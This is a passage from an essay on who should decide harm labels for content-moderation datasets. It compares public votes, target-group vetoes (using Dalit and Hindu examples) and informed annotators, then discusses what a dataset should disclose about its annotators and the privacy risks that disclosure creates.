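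However, denying Hindus a special vote wouldn't save the novelist's post. The public would then decide, and 54% of them call the post harmful. A majority loses little by failing the test because it can usually win an ordinary vote. Protecting the novelist requires a limit on what any vote can remove.

### People with tested knowledge

People can speak usefully for others without resembling them. Chasalow and Levy give the example of American crop reporting. In 1862, a farming magazine asked readers in every town to choose someone of good judgment to report on the local crops, and the new US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were useful because they knew unusually well what was growing on their neighbors' land, even though they weren't typical farmers.

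A fact-checker who follows caste politics could do something similar for harm labels by explaining the remark about the courthouse. The knowledge can come from outside a university. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes a study of tweets by vulnerable people in Chicago. Student annotators consistently saw less aggression than people from the community did. The community members may have understood the threats better, or may have been more protective of their neighbors, as the review suggests.

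Developers can test whether annotators know what coded insults mean, but not who is right about how much an insult hurts or whether it hurts enough to justify removing a post. The two Kenyan fact-checkers knew their country's politics well and still disagreed about whether the Kikuyu were a minority. Chakraborti and colleagues plan to compare their public scores with the views of "local experts", but acknowledge that it's hard to say who is an expert when judgments depend partly on opinion.

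The crop reporters also show the limits of relying on informed people. By the 1920s, the reports had become inaccurate, partly because neighbors misled the reporters. The department first asked farmers to report only on their own farms and eventually turned to random samples. The harvest can show that a crop estimate was wrong, but nothing comparable shows when a fact-checker has misjudged how a community feels about a post.

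Self-selection makes such mistakes more likely. People become activists because they care strongly about a problem, so they may tolerate more removals than others would. Activists interviewed for Uli didn't mind a tool that hid too much, but the novelist might. Activists may answer to an organization's members and fact-checkers to an employer, but neither group has to answer to the people whose posts they label.

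These weaknesses don't mean that only members of a group should defend its interests. Chasalow and Levy point out that protecting rights may require specialists, such as legal advocates, who work with a community without belonging to it. A lawyer who isn't Muslim could explain why the novelist should be free to criticize an epic. But they warn that designers who stand in for a community may make false assumptions about what its members want.

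### Combining the three

The table shows how each approach would handle the two posts.

| Who decides | Comment about the judge | Novelist's post |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the public | Stays up | Comes down |
| Public vote, with leniency when people disagree | Stays up | Probably stays up |
| Majority of the target group | Comes down | Comes down |
| Target group if it passes Mansbridge's three questions, otherwise the public | Comes down | Comes down |
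| People with tested knowledge | Probably comes down | Depends on who they are |

The last entry is uncertain because scholars of literature and Hindu religious leaders could both know the epic thoroughly and disagree about the post.

One way to combine these approaches is to let the public vote but give the target group a veto over a "harmless" label. If any one of five Dalit annotators could veto the label, a post that only 20% of Dalits found harmful would come down 67% of the time. If a veto required three of the five, that post would come down only 6% of the time, while the comment about the judge would come down 94% of the time.

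The veto also has to belong to the target group. Chen and Lee tried removing a comment whenever any one of five moderators wanted it gone, and protection remained unequal overall. This rule removes more of what everybody dislikes but gives no special weight to what a small group dislikes.

Mansbridge warns that vetoes in politics favor the status quo, and that it's hard to define which disadvantaged groups deserve one. In moderation, the status quo is usually to leave a post up, so a veto over "harmless" labels favors removal instead. The target group would also need a veto over "harmful" labels to protect people who use a reclaimed word in a friendly way that the majority calls harmful. A platform that gave Dalits this second veto would have to accept their judgment when they wanted a post left up.

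Publishing separate labels for the public and the target group is less drastic. A tool that filters what one person sees could follow the target group's label, while a platform deciding whether to delete a post for everyone could require more agreement. Separate labels also make it harder for a platform to use a single number to hide its choice between the two groups.

Discussion before voting would restore some of what Moseley-Braun contributed to the Senate. Annotators could vote alone, read one another's anonymous reasons and then vote again. The dataset should keep both votes, because discussion can produce agreement through social pressure as well as understanding. Many people might change their minds about the comment on the judge once they learned what it referred to, but fewer would do so about the post on the novelist, which everyone already understands. Comparing the two votes would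 help separate ignorance from disagreement over values.

A lone Dalit annotator may hesitate to challenge four colleagues, and giving a reason could reveal their caste even anonymously. Panels would need several Dalit members, or a written explanation from someone outside the panel. Chakraborti and colleagues compare annotators to jurors, who hear witnesses before they decide. Annotators could read a short note on what a post means and how members of the target group reacted to it before labeling it.

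That suggests a division of labor in which people with tested knowledge explain what a post means, members of the target group judge how much it hurts, and the public decides how much harm justifies removal. The weight given to each group would depend on the kind of harm. Judging bomb instructions mainly requires technical knowledge, while judging a coded caste insult requires both knowledge and the target group's view. The public has a stronger claim to decide when the post is an ordinary political argument.

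This wouldn't protect Dalits if most of the public understood an insult and didn't care. So a platform would need a rule that the target group's judgment prevails when people are attacked for their caste. It would also need a rule that no vote can remove criticism of a religious text merely because believers dislike it. Under those rules, the comment about the judge would come down and the novelist's post would stay up.

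Somebody still has to decide which rule applies, and the boundary isn't always clear, because people often attack a religious group by mocking its beliefs. A post that ridicules a ritual during a riot may endanger worshippers, including members of a majority in a neighborhood where they are outnumbered. The rules also rest on a judgment, made before any vote, that religious feelings deserve less protection than people do, and many people would reject it. A public vote and a target-group veto also depend on value judgments, about whose opinion should count and for how much, but written rules at least let people see and challenge the judgments behind them.

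### What a dataset has to disclose

Describing annotators as "local" or "representative" doesn't tell readers who decided a label. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "representative" is rarely enough on its own. Dataset creators should specify which population the annotators represent and in what respect, and readers need several other facts to check the claim.

| What to disclose | What it lets readers check | Risk to annotators |
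|---|---|---|
| The exact question and instructions | Whether annotators gave their own views or applied somebody else's rule | None |
| Eligibility rule and recruitment channel | Who could take part | Low, unless the channel is very small |
| Aggregation rule, vetoes and discarded items | Whose judgments could overrule others | None |
| Pay, and penalties for unusual answers | Whether annotators could afford to disagree | Low |
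| Makeup of the pool, including groups the posts attack | Who took part and who was missing | Moderate to high |
| Votes on each item, by group | Whether one group repeatedly lost | High for small groups |

Payment belongs in the table because it can give the deciding voice to the people who commissioned the labels. According to the review by Munir and colleagues, annotators on some platforms report that unusual answers can lead to rejected payments and penalties. A Dalit annotator who expects to lose money for disagreeing with the majority may give the majority's answer, and the published votes would then look like agreement.

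The privacy risk is largest in the last two rows of the table. The Indian pilot published personal details for each of its 17 tweet annotators, and no two annotators have the same details. Removing age, education and occupation would still leave nine people with a unique combination of sex, caste category, religion and state. Three would still be unique if only caste category and religion were published. These three, the only annotators who aren't Hindu, are the easiest to identify, and they are also the ones whose presence readers most need to verify.

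Publishing separate totals for each trait would help, as would reporting votes only for groups of at least ten people. Even then, a unanimous vote reveals how every member voted. Developers could keep the detailed records with an independent institution that lets approved researchers run analyses without seeing individual rows. This would require trust in the institution, and a government might force it to hand over the records.

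If a group's members face prison or violence, publishing even the total number of annotators from that group may be unsafe. Chasalow and Levy cite a workshop called "Please Don't Include Us" as a reminder that people may have good reasons to stay out of a dataset. In such cases, a developer can say that it has withheld details about some annotators for their safety. Readers would have to trust that the group took part, but they could still see the question, the eligibility rule and the aggregation rule, none of which identifies anyone.
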